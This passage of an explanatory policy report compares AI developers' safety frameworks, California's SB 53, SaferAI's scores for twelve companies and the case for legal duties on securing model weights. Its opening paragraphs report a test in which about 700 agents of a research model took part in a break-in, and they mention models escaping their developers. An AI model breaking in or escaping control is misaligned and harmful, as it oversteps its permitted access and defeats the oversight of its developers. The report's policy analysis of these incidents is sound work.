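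OpenAI's framework may have had little effect on the test. According to the 2025 analysis, a High cybersecurity rating probably requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model when OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale. OpenAI may not have counted the test as a large-scale deployment, because only a few staff used the research model. But about 700 agents took part in the break-in, so the number of staff was a poor guide to the possible harm.

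California law requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED points out that no comparable law requires public disclosure when a developer's model escapes. Even a report under SB 53 goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not the public. Voluntary disclosure has varied in speed. When KQED published its account in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed such failures. Google did not confirm its May incident until September.

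State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but that the work is not finished. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill and signed SB 53 only after changes meant to overcome industry opposition.

### How the company frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, then mostly at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, published an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

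Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods.

The category on reducing risks includes security against theft, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that a model is safe. The median score for the whole category was 21%, and the best commitments combined reached 54%. Companies tended to promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance, so a reader could not tell what a company would do after a worrying test result for a model such as Heron.

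The scores measure written commitments, not the security of any data centre, so a company with excellent security and a brief policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not keep these commitments, that the scores reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is, and that scoring involves judgement.

The scores are also out of date for the three developers discussed here. Google's extra protection against insiders, added in April, would probably count in its favour. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is harder to judge because it added public security goals, regular reports and outside review in some circumstances, but dropped an earlier promise to reduce risks to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. OpenAI has added a document about its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues found that internal audits were a weakness across the industry,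 with seven of the twelve companies scoring zero. The accord's auditors and board committees would address this weakness, but only if the companies set them up.

KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain limits. OpenAI and Anthropic still paused some of their work in the second half of 2026.

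### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Companies can change their own policies quickly when they learn something new. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while a legislature might need years to make one change. Company staff also know details about their models and systems that lawmakers do not. These are good reasons to let the developer choose its encryption or access software.

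The same flexibility lets a company relax a rule that becomes burdensome. Anthropic acknowledges the competitive pressure behind its rewrite. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could do less safety research. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of a catastrophe. If all its rivals make such arguments, it promises to match their protections or delay until it can. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and it admits that it will often have too little information.

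This problem is the best argument for legal duties. If every developer of a model like Heron had to reach the same level of security before training, none would fall behind the others by doing so. Competitors in countries without the rule would still have an advantage, which is why Anthropic wants governments to harmonise their rules.

Existing laws only partly provide such a common minimum. California lets companies write their own plans and penalises companies that break them. A company may respond by promising less, or by putting its more ambitious goals in a document the law doesn't cover. OpenAI and Anthropic both use separate documents for some legal requirements. Laws define risks differently, which is an ordinary reason to do this, but it may mean regulators can enforce only the less ambitious promises. California's maximum fine of $1 million is also small compared with the reported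 $78 million cost of training GPT-4, a model from 2023.

A law that required every developer to use one kind of hardware protection could force them to keep using a product even after it turned out to be flawed. A better rule would specify which attackers a company must be able to stop, let the company choose its methods, and have an outside auditor check the result. The EU Code comes closest to this, but it lets each developer set much of the goal itself.

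Some developers now support stronger laws. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier (Amodei, 2026). None of these measures is specifically about protecting model weights, although an audit could cover it.

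A federal law could also replace stricter state rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged an earlier draft bill that leaked from the company "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Heron's developer would find one national standard simpler to follow than several state ones. That standard would make the weights safer only if it required more than California and New York do, which both still let the developer decide the level of security.
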